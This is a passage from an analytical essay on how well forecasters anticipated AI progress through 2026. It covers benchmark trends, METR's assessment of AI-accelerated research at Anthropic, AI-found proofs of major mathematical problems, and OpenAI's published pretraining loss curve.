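A comparison of two DeepSeek models avoids this problem. DeepSeek built R1 from the same pretrained network as its ordinary model V3, which came out less than a month earlier. V3 scored 133.1 and R1 139.7. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, an ordinary model with an unusually large training run, scored 137.6 in February 2025, five points below o1's score two months earlier. Reasoning training evidently added a good deal that more pretraining had not.

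It is less clear that reasoning training explains the whole change of pace. An earlier Epoch AI analysis dates the break in ECI to April 2024, when growth became about 90 percent faster, and a 40 percent acceleration in METR's time horizons to October 2024. The April date is five months before the first reasoning model. The best scores in the middle of each March help to explain it:

| March | Best model | ECI | Gain over the year |
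|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 | |
| 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 126.5 | 0.3 |
| 2025 | o1 | 142.7 | 16.2 |
| 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 | 15.9 |

Scores barely rose in the year after GPT-4, but non-reasoning models then began to improve before o1 arrived. The best non-reasoning score rose by 11 points in the year from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4.5, not far below the pace of reasoning models. Epoch AI's figure of 6 points a year averages this fast stretch with the slow one before it. Part of the measured acceleration may therefore be a recovery from that slow year. But it is uncertain whether the year was slow, because GPT-4's score could plausibly be anywhere from 121 to 130.

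Time horizons show a change in growth rate more clearly than a sudden jump. The newsletter Understanding AI gives METR's estimates for four models, which we can use to calculate how quickly horizons doubled.

| Model | Released | Time horizon | Doubling time since the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 months |
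| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3 months |

On this measure o1 itself was unremarkable, and the faster pace came afterwards.

Forecasters in 2024 had neither series, since METR published its time horizons in March 2025 and ECI came out later that year. Even with ECI, a forecaster in early 2024 would have seen a plateau. Pretraining loss showed no sign of the faster trend either. Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's loss fell only slowly from 2022 through 2025. In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, which became GPT-4.5, was a smaller improvement than GPT-4 had been. The report was right about that model, but it was wrong to infer from it that AI progress was slowing, because reasoning models had already arrived.

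### Eight curves and four measures

In April 2026 Epoch AI tested the acceleration more carefully. It used ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML, which asks models to write code for unusual machine-learning problems. It compared eight candidate curves, ranging from a single straight line to a hyperbola that becomes infinite on a particular date. One candidate had separate lines for reasoning models and all other models.

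The test imitates a forecaster's work. For ECI, the researchers began with models released up to June 2024, fitted each curve to them, and measured how badly it predicted the next six months. They then added one more model, refitted the curves and measured again, until they had used all the data. They also repeated the analysis with daily values, because companies now release models more often, and that alone can look like faster progress.

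On three of the four measures, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several steadily accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so it is unclear from the data how fast progress will be from here. The cause is also unclear, because in the same few months developers began to use more reinforcement learning and more test-time compute, and models began to write out their reasoning.

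This is good evidence that a break occurred, but the winning curve could not have been used to predict it. Fitting a line for reasoning models requires several of them, and none existed before September 2024.

WeirdML scores showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted them best. Epoch AI suggests that the test's restrictions may be responsible. A model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools, and developers have not concentrated on this setting in training. The series also includes only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a break could easily go undetected. If the result is real, the speed-up was uneven even within programming.

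Epoch AI warns that the three accelerating measures are weighted heavily towards programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. Tasks such as advising a client or writing a good essay have no answer that a computer can check, and progress on them may not have sped up.

OpenAI's own results for o1-preview fit this warning. People who compared its answers with GPT-4o's strongly preferred o1-preview for data analysis, programming and mathematics, but not for some writing tasks. Progress on OSWorld, where models carry out simple computer tasks such as adding page numbers to a document, points to a broader gain, although a computer can check those results too. The best score rose from 24.5 to 72.6 percent in 2025.

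Reasoning training resembles AlphaZero's method, which could learn any of several games as long as each had a clear winner. Reasoning training also needs a clear result, but a single network keeps everything it learns, from algebra to repairing software. Reasoning models are therefore more general than game-playing systems. The case for a jump in generality over GPT-4 is weaker, because GPT-4 could already attempt nearly any written task. The faster trend measured from 2024 mostly reflects models solving harder problems in the fields where solutions are easiest to check.

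### A second break at Anthropic?

Another acceleration may have begun in late 2025. The main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, compute and staffing. They relied on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, and included unreleased models. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other choices of method gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

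METR also tentatively guessed that about 80 percent of the current acceleration came from AI systems helping with the research. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and progress without its help would be about 1.2 times as fast as before. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change.

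Outsiders can't check the 80 percent figure because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), disputed METR's explanation in November 2026. The argument starts by separating the companies. The acceleration of 2024 was really an acceleration at OpenAI, whose models then led the field, so the trend for the best model and the trend for OpenAI became almost the same. Anthropic's models did not speed up that year. They did so in late 2025, also roughly twofold, and Anthropic caught up. Each company therefore had one speed-up, and the frontier is not moving four times as fast as it did before 2024. If so, Anthropic may simply have got the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI, with no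 need for a new cause.

As a rough check, the table shows how much each company's best ECI score rose in the year to 1 August, based on Epoch AI's public scores.

| Year to August | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2.6 | 10.5 |
| 2025 | 18.7 | 13.0 |
| 2026 | 14.2 | 19.5 |

The timing fits nostalgebraist's account. OpenAI's pace rose sharply after the summer of 2024 and did not rise again, while Anthropic's fastest year was the last one. The sizes of the increases fit less well. OpenAI's pace far more than doubled, partly because its previous year was so slow, and Anthropic's rose by a factor closer to one and a half.

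Whether the field as a whole sped up a second time depends on how we treat o1. The best public score rose by about 15 points a year from March 2024 to October 2025 and at the same rate from then until August 2026, so by this comparison there was no second speedup. But the first period includes o1's sudden lead. If we treat that lead as a one-off jump and measure from o1's release, the score rose by only about 9 points a year before October 2025, and the later rate is some 60 percent faster.

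METR's result is similarly ambiguous. Its estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might be too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks. A simpler explanation, on the lab-by-lab account, is that other companies had already sped up in 2024, so their later progress looks less remarkable by comparison.

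Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, well before the trend for its models changed. This is a difficulty for nostalgebraist's explanation, which works only if the company did not use the method on a large scale until late that year. That is possible, and METR itself thinks factors other than AI assistance probably contributed in late 2025. METR and nostalgebraist disagree mainly about what has kept the pace high since then.

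The shape of the change is also in dispute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos, Anthropic's strongest line of models, with no change of pace. He argues that the unreleased models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart without the mid-sized Sonnet models and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as before, also fits well. A larger model could produce such a jump, in which case AI assistance would explain less of the progress.

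OpenAI's figures on its own research provide some indirect evidence. Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI's researchers used about ten times as many tokens in November 2026 as in July, yet the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. If AI assistance had doubled Anthropic's pace, one would expect a similar effect at OpenAI, whose models are nearly as good. This objection is reasonable but weak, because researchers could also make faster progress by choosing better experiments, which a count of experiments would miss.

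Others think the effect is already large. Anthropic's safety policy has a "dramatic acceleration" threshold, which requires capabilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and for AI to plausibly be the cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interprets METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has crossed this threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material.

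Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers what else could explain the faster progress if AI assistance did not. Growth in training compute did not speed up, so either other inputs, such as hiring or compute for experiments, grew much faster, or a given amount of research now brings more progress than it used to. In the second case, a company could keep up the faster pace for a while even without AI assistance.

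If Anthropic's break was a late version of OpenAI's, its scores should now rise along a steeper but straight line, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If AI assistance is instead the main cause, better models should speed up the research further and the line should keep bending upwards. A year of data is too little to tell which explanation is right, particularly when the estimate depends so much on one family of models.

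Few specialists had predicted a doubling. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

### The 2025 survey

Forecasters did much better at predicting 2025, the first full year of reasoning models. AI Digest, a website about AI progress, collected predictions from 421 people, mostly recruited through its newsletter and social media. Nearly three quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI, though usually five years or less. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the best results at the end of the year.

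| Benchmark | Best score after o3's announcement | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is an expert's result) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (faults in software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

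The forecasts erred in both directions, unlike those of 2022. On SWE-bench, respondents expected scores to keep climbing quickly towards the maximum, and some pointed out that companies train models specifically to do well on it. On Cybench, some respondents judged the tasks too hard and did not extrapolate the existing trend. Others expected companies to avoid reporting high scores because these might alarm regulators.

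Timing probably explains most of the respondents' success. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, so many respondents could see that the new method worked and had only to judge how far it would go in a year. All five benchmarks can also be scored by computer, and reasoning training works best on tasks of that kind. Respondents who expected machines to surpass humans at everything by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later. The survey is evidence that informed people can project a trend after it has changed, which is much easier than predicting the change.

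They did far worse on revenue. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Annualised revenue is the current rate of sales scaled up to a full year. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. But many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure for the end of 2024, about $6.4 billion, gives only $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew about 4.8-fold.

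A single growth rate for the whole industry hid a difference between the companies. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. At the end of 2024 they stood at about $5.5 billion and $0.9 billion. Extending each separately, with 3.5 for OpenAI, gives

5.5 × 3.5 + 0.9 × 10 = $28 billion

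which is close to the result even without xAI. A respondent would still have needed the nerve to assume that Anthropic could grow tenfold again, and such rates rarely last.

Revenue reflects whatever customers find useful, so in principle it covers a wider range of tasks than five technical benchmarks. But it can also grow because more people buy the same service, so its unexpected rise is only weak evidence that models had become useful for more kinds of work than the benchmark scores implied. The respondents overestimated another effect outside the benchmarks, public concern about technology. They expected 2 percent of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but about 0.6 percent did.

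## Research mathematics in 2026

Forecasters predicted the 2025 score on FrontierMath almost exactly, but hardly any predicted the advances of late 2026. Between September and November of that year, AI systems settled two of the most famous open problems in mathematics and made progress on hundreds of others, decades before most specialists had expected.

### Three months of proofs

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute named seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for each. One of the six still open in the summer of 2026 concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which engineers use to design aircraft and forecast the weather. For a fluid of constant density (set to 1 here), they are

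∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity (which smooths out motion), and f is any outside force. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts smooth must stay smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in finite time.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, gives a proof that a fluid's speed can grow without limit. A smooth force acting on a fluid at rest can create a vortex that shrinks, stretches and spins ever faster, while the total energy stays finite. The official problem has four versions, two of which allow an outside force, and proving any one of them is enough to solve it.

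OpenAI had been training a new model since 28 August. On 1 September its staff heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and they set teams of AI agents to work on all the open ones. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. The staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them that solution, and passed useful ideas between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, a weaker model, took another 17 hours to translate it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

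People chose the problem and steered the search. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called the solution a milestone partly because mathematicians and AI models had produced it together.

OpenAI's next results needed much less help. After trying about 4,000 open problems, it released 722 manuscripts on 372 of them on 6 October. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result used roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation.

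Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count full solutions to 63 percent of the 372 problems and special-case solutions to another 27 percent. About 42 percent came with a complete Lean proof. OpenAI soon withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for work at this level.

One of the October papers came close to the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which starts from the sum

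ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and extends to nearly all complex numbers s. The important zeros of this function lie in a strip where the real part of s is between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis places all of them on the line at ½. Their positions determine how far the number of primes below x can stray from the standard estimate. OpenAI's model proved that no zeros lie above 7/8, which limits the error to roughly x^(7/8). The full hypothesis lowers this to roughly x^(1/2). For x = 10²⁴, the limit falls from about 10²¹ to about 10¹².

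Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann Hypothesis on 20 November, after months of work with Claude. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge published only the Lean code, about 17 million lines. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after volunteers had confirmed that the code proves the right statement and several independently written checkers had accepted it.

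### What people had expected

In December 2024 AI Impacts asked more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top AI conferences when AI would solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium problem. The median answer was about 2054, as Todd reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). The median in the 2023 survey was 27 years away, or about 2050, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. Such estimates are too rough for a four-year difference to mean much. But OpenAI released its first reasoning models between the two surveys, and this evidently did not lead researchers to expect a solution sooner.

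Later forecasts were less pessimistic, though still far off. The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel regularly collects predictions about AI from experts, superforecasters and the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert saw a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. The figure for 2030 was 20 percent, according to Aigazine's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030*. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, gave a 7 percent chance of a solution by December 2027.

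The median forecast on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?*, which opened in October 2024, was December 2035, with a 26.5 percent chance of a solution before 2030. Only 17 people had made forecasts. The question also required the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof, so OpenAI's steering of its agents could arguably disqualify the Navier–Stokes result. These conditions explain some of the gap between the forecast and events.

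A few people did expect a solution. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium problem, perhaps within a year and a half. The problem turned out to be Navier–Stokes. Another company found the proof, and Hassabis's date was off by about two months. LEAP participants who gave high probabilities often cited the remark, while those who gave low ones usually ignored it or dismissed it as corporate promotion. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, also predicted major progress on open problems. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a frequent critic of AI companies, called this "pure fantasy".

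Those two forecasts meet the requirement that someone wrote down the right conclusion, but outsiders had little way to check them. AI company leaders often say a breakthrough is near, and ignoring them had usually been safe.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

Forecasts of AI progress were wrong in many areas, and furthest off in mathematics. Todd compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

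| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% at the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (contest programming) | 23% at the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task a model completes 80% of the time | 3 hours at the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion at the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
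| Share of work tasks done with AI | 4% at the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Even *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very fast progress, underestimated AI revenue. It put the largest AI company's annual revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion. But Todd cites an estimate that events overall have moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as in the scenario.

Todd's prediction of a six-hour horizon for the end of 2026 looks about right, and most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment. The forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies may prove too high. Todd chose which forecasts to score, and the misses are not independent, as in the 2022 tournament.

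Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. Many of Todd's forecasts therefore fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, which was sensible but turned out to be wrong because the faster trend continued.

### Did FrontierMath give a warning?

Todd also underrated small increases in low scores. A rise from 2 to 4 percent is as large a step as a rise from 10 to 20 percent, but many people would compare it to a rise from 10 to 12 percent.

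This follows from σ(x), the S-shaped formula that links ability to scores. When a task is far too hard for a model, σ(x) is almost equal to eˣ, so equal gains in ability multiply the score by the same factor. Todd's rule can't hold near the top, since a score of 60 percent can't double. Log-odds follow the rule at low scores and also account for the 100 percent ceiling.

A forecaster at the end of 2025 could have extended the previous year's trend on either scale, but would have had to choose whether to start it before or after o3 raised the score from 2 to 24 percent in December 2024. The estimates below assume that the score reached 40 percent a year later.

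| Starting score, December 2024 | Estimate for September 2026, in percentage points | Estimate in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, before o3 | 67% | 89% |
| 24%, with o3 | 51% | 53% |

The actual score was 94 percent. A log-odds forecast would have been very good, but only if the forecaster expected progress as fast as in a year that included o3's sudden rise. If o3 was a one-off gain from a new method, as Epoch AI's best-fitting curve for reasoning models implies, the lower row was the natural choice. In log-odds, the September score was about three and a half years ahead of the slower trend but only two or three months ahead of the faster one.

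FrontierMath was therefore a useful warning that AI might soon answer the benchmark's remaining questions. By the end of 2025, even the most cautious of these calculations exceeded Todd's August forecast of 32 percent, because the score itself was already above that. But to infer that AI would soon solve open problems, a forecaster also had to assume how much harder those problems were.

### From known answers to open problems

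Todd had expected a large gap between FrontierMath questions and open problems, with good reason. The author of a FrontierMath question already knows the answer, so some route to it must exist. With an open problem, nobody may know whether the statement is true or whether current methods can settle it, and experts have usually tried the obvious approaches. The model also has to write a complete argument, which one false step can ruin, whereas a FrontierMath answer can be right even if some of the reasoning is wrong.

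In 2025 mathematicians tried AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, on 67 problems. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known result on 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on the rest. One of the mathematicians thought a specialist could have obtained any one of the improvements with a few months' work.

In October 2025, OpenAI researchers announced mathematical breakthroughs by GPT-5 and faced a backlash, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. GPT-5 had only found solutions that mathematicians had already published. This conspicuous false alarm gave readers some reason to discount the next such announcement.

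The evidence became much stronger in 2026. In February OpenAI tried all ten problems of First Proof, a set of research problems that specialists had already solved. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that at least a couple had been open for years before the people who set them found solutions. In May an OpenAI model settled the unit distance problem, an 80-year-old question about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In August OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* added ten results in fields from coding theory to quantum complexity, and the tokens used to find all ten would have cost roughly $2,000.

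That same month Anthropic asked Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that Claude did not find a proof but raised the share of zeros known to satisfy the hypothesis from at least 41.6 percent to at least 67.2 percent. Anyone who followed these results had one to four months' notice that famous problems were within reach, but the surveys had closed long before then.

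Forecasters correctly expected a large gap between benchmark scores and success on open problems. The best models scored 94 percent on FrontierMath in September, while OpenAI's stronger internal model fully solved only about 6 percent of the roughly 4,000 open problems it tried. But forecasters were wrong to think that such a gap would prevent important successes. A prize problem has to be solved only once, and a 6 percent success rate still meant about 240 solved problems.

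Small tests can easily miss an ability to solve open problems if the model rarely succeeds. A model that solves 1 percent of open problems has about a 90 percent chance of solving none in a set of ten. Given 4,000 problems, it would solve about 40, enough to make headlines. The jump in published results between August and October was therefore partly due to an increase in the number of attempts.

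Benchmarks also gave little indication of what a much larger effort could achieve, because nobody had tested 10,000 agents sharing ideas for days on FrontierMath. The agents working on Navier–Stokes wrote about 130 billion tokens. Leech and colleagues estimate that a typical October result took between 1 and 20 million tokens, so the Navier–Stokes project used at least 6,500 times as many.

Open problems seem to have required fewer wholly new ideas than many people thought. Leech and colleagues discuss the paper that proved the zeta function's zeros have real parts below 7/8. It proves a new technical result, but describes its contribution as making two existing methods work together. If many problems were open mainly because no specialist had combined the right known methods, a model with broad knowledge of the literature had an advantage that the usual argument about novel insight did not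 account for. This explanation is easier to give after the proofs than before, and it may not apply to the Riemann proof, whose ideas mathematicians have only begun to study.

### A broader system or a deeper mathematician?

Mathematics suits reasoning training especially well, because Lean can check a whole proof, not just a final answer. In *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* (2026), written the day after the October release, Marcus argues that the new system might be a real step towards AGI or might merely exploit Lean and artificial training data, "with no generality whatsoever". In his view, OpenAI had disclosed too little about its method for outsiders to tell which.

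On this reading, 2026 resembles the AlphaGo period, except that the advances are confined to one checkable domain rather than one game. The breadth of the results within mathematics doesn't refute this reading, because even in fields as different as fluid dynamics and number theory, a proof is either valid or not.

The way the models worked is some evidence against the narrowest version of Marcus's suggestion. For Navier–Stokes, the agents first found an ordinary mathematical argument, which another model then translated into Lean. The ten August results followed the same order. The systems weren't simply searching through formal proofs until the checker accepted one, though Lean may still have been important in training.

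eWeek also reports that the unit distance result came from a general-purpose reasoning model that OpenAI had neither trained specifically for mathematics nor aimed at that problem, which is a clear difference from AlphaGo. An open problem is also a fairly strict test of handling unfamiliar tasks, because no training text can contain the answer. Even so, a general-purpose model can improve much more in one subject than in others, so its wide range doesn't settle whether the range itself grew.

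Better evidence comes from work that no program can grade. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in fields from architecture to video animation. People judge whether a client would consider the result at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent in 2025 met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic reports 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

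That is a gain of 3.3 in log-odds in about a year, close to the 3.5 gain in FrontierMath scores in the year to December 2025. So the improvement extended beyond proofs. Projects such as animated advertisements require taste and attention to a client's wishes, which reinforcement learning on contest problems does not directly train.

The index is weaker evidence for a jump, as opposed to a large improvement. It has no scores from before October 2025, so nobody can say how far the new score is above an earlier trend. Much of the rise also came with one release, since two other recent models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored only about 21 percent. The index includes only projects that a freelancer can deliver as files, which excludes most work with people or physical objects.

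AI made a clear jump in depth in mathematics. It plausibly made one in generality as well, though the evidence for that comes more from the freelance projects than from the Riemann hypothesis. Confirming a jump in generality would require a break in several unrelated domains, and one year of results on one index is too little to show that, especially when the best model still falls short of the professional on nearly 60 percent of the projects.

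## Which leading indicators exist at the end of 2026

Surveys gave almost no warning of the mathematical results of 2026, and the clearest benchmark results came only a few months earlier. A better indicator would change before abilities do, cover many kinds of task, and be visible to people outside the company that trains the model. Pretraining loss changes earliest of the current candidates, but outsiders have rarely been able to see it.

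### OpenAI's loss curve

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5. Pachocki admits that competitors can now see more clearly where OpenAI stands, but thinks companies urgently need a shared measure. He wants them to adopt common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and each company to stop at each limit until it can understand and monitor its models well enough to continue.

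OpenAI measured the loss on a sample of its own code that it keeps out of training. Raising e to the power of minus the loss gives the probability that the model typically assigned to the correct token (the geometric mean). The losses below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
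| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% |

An increase from 40 to 47 percent compounds because it applies to every token. Over a passage of 100 tokens, it makes the actual text e^(0.15 × 100), or about 3 million, times more probable.

Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Before that date the loss fell by 0.022 a year, and afterwards by 0.156, which is 7.1 times as fast. This is a change of pace, so the lead over the old trend grows with time:

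lead in years = (7.1 − 1) × years since the break

By late November, nine months after the break, the lead was about 4.6 years, similar to AlphaGo's lead over earlier Go programs. Each further month at the new pace adds another half year. These figures depend on the ratio of the new pace to the old one, which varies with how one fits the trend. METR gives a range of about four to ten for this ratio, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article from the Swedish technology site Techkoll. That puts the lead between two and seven years.

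The old trend is also an unreliable baseline because nearly all of the fall came in one step between two models, followed by a long flat stretch. GPT-4's loss was 0.08 below GPT-3.5's, about as much as a rate of 0.022 a year would give over the whole period from 2022 to February 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they came out almost three years apart. If we started the line at GPT-4, the earlier rate would be close to zero, and the lead in years would be enormous but mean very little.

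The average rate over the flat and steep stretches together is more stable. From GPT-4 to the model at 0.76, the loss fell by 0.15 in about three and a half years, or 0.04 a year. The pace since February is less than four times that average.

### What bent the curve?

One explanation is that AI systems now help design their successors' training. METR had already tentatively guessed that most of the acceleration at Anthropic came from such help. OpenAI expects more such help. Pachocki thinks a burst of better training algorithms could arrive as early as 2027, with AI helping to discover them. If AI assistance is the main cause, the loss should keep falling at the new pace or faster.

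gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a duller explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, which gw regards as common knowledge. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model known as Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the company fixed its problems with large training runs, applied all the improvements that its researchers had meanwhile found, and then used computing power it had not yet been able to exploit. gw guesses that GPT-6.2 Astra, or an internal model built on the same pretrained network, found the Navier–Stokes proof. That would leave five or six months between Spud and the next network, and outside estimates put the length of a very large training run at three or four months, so the dates fit. gw does not claim to know that this is what happened, but thinks any other explanation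 has to beat it, and that METR should have discussed it.

Anthropic's loss curve, published on 4 December, is some evidence for gw's account. Techkoll reports that METR sees a faster fall in Anthropic's loss in 2026 too, but a less distinct one than in OpenAI's. METR suggests this is partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years before, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. We would expect this pattern if OpenAI had stalled and had a backlog to clear. If AI assistance were the main cause, the break should be at least as sharp at Anthropic, where METR found that assistance to be so important. The comparison is rough because the two companies measure loss on different text.

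Some of the bend could also come from the measurement. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this. A tokenizer that cuts the same code into fewer, longer tokens makes each one harder to predict. With 2 percent fewer tokens, an equally good model's loss would rise from 0.91 to about 0.93, enough to hide about ten months of progress at the old rate. The 2024 change could therefore have made the earlier years look flatter than they were and exaggerated the contrast, though it can't have caused a break in 2026.

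The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact. OpenAI admits that its sample of unseen code is small. Recent models also train on more code than older ones did, so their loss on code could fall faster than their loss on anything else. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, give a reason to take this concern about training data seriously. They trained small models on every combination of public methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data improved results as much as a twelvefold increase in compute would have, while better model designs and training methods were equivalent to only a 3.7-fold increase. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, about a ten-millionth of a leading model's compute, so the ratio may be different for leading models.

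To check the point about code, Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* measured open-weight models' loss on code, web pages and a miscellaneous collection, all written after the models' training data ended. The three losses were closely correlated, which makes it less likely that OpenAI's choice of code created the break. Mowshowitz also doubts that the break is an artefact.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. If the new models lie on the old scaling law, OpenAI simply trained bigger models, and outsiders could have anticipated the fall from its chip purchases. If the new models lie below the old scaling law, the methods or the data improved.

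On present evidence, gw's explanation, a backlog of human research, looks the strongest, though it doesn't rule out help from AI. The backlog and AI-help explanations make different predictions for 2027. If OpenAI has been drawing on a backlog, the yearly change in its loss should return to about 0.04, the longer-run average, once the backlog is used up.

### A loss without a list of abilities

Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's objection that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's chart. Few-shot learning was a surprise in 2020 for the same reason. We know that groundbreaking mathematics began at a loss of about 0.76 because OpenAI reported it afterwards. Someone told in January 2026 that the loss would reach 0.76 by the autumn would have had no reason to bet on Navier–Stokes rather than on, say, robotics or novels.

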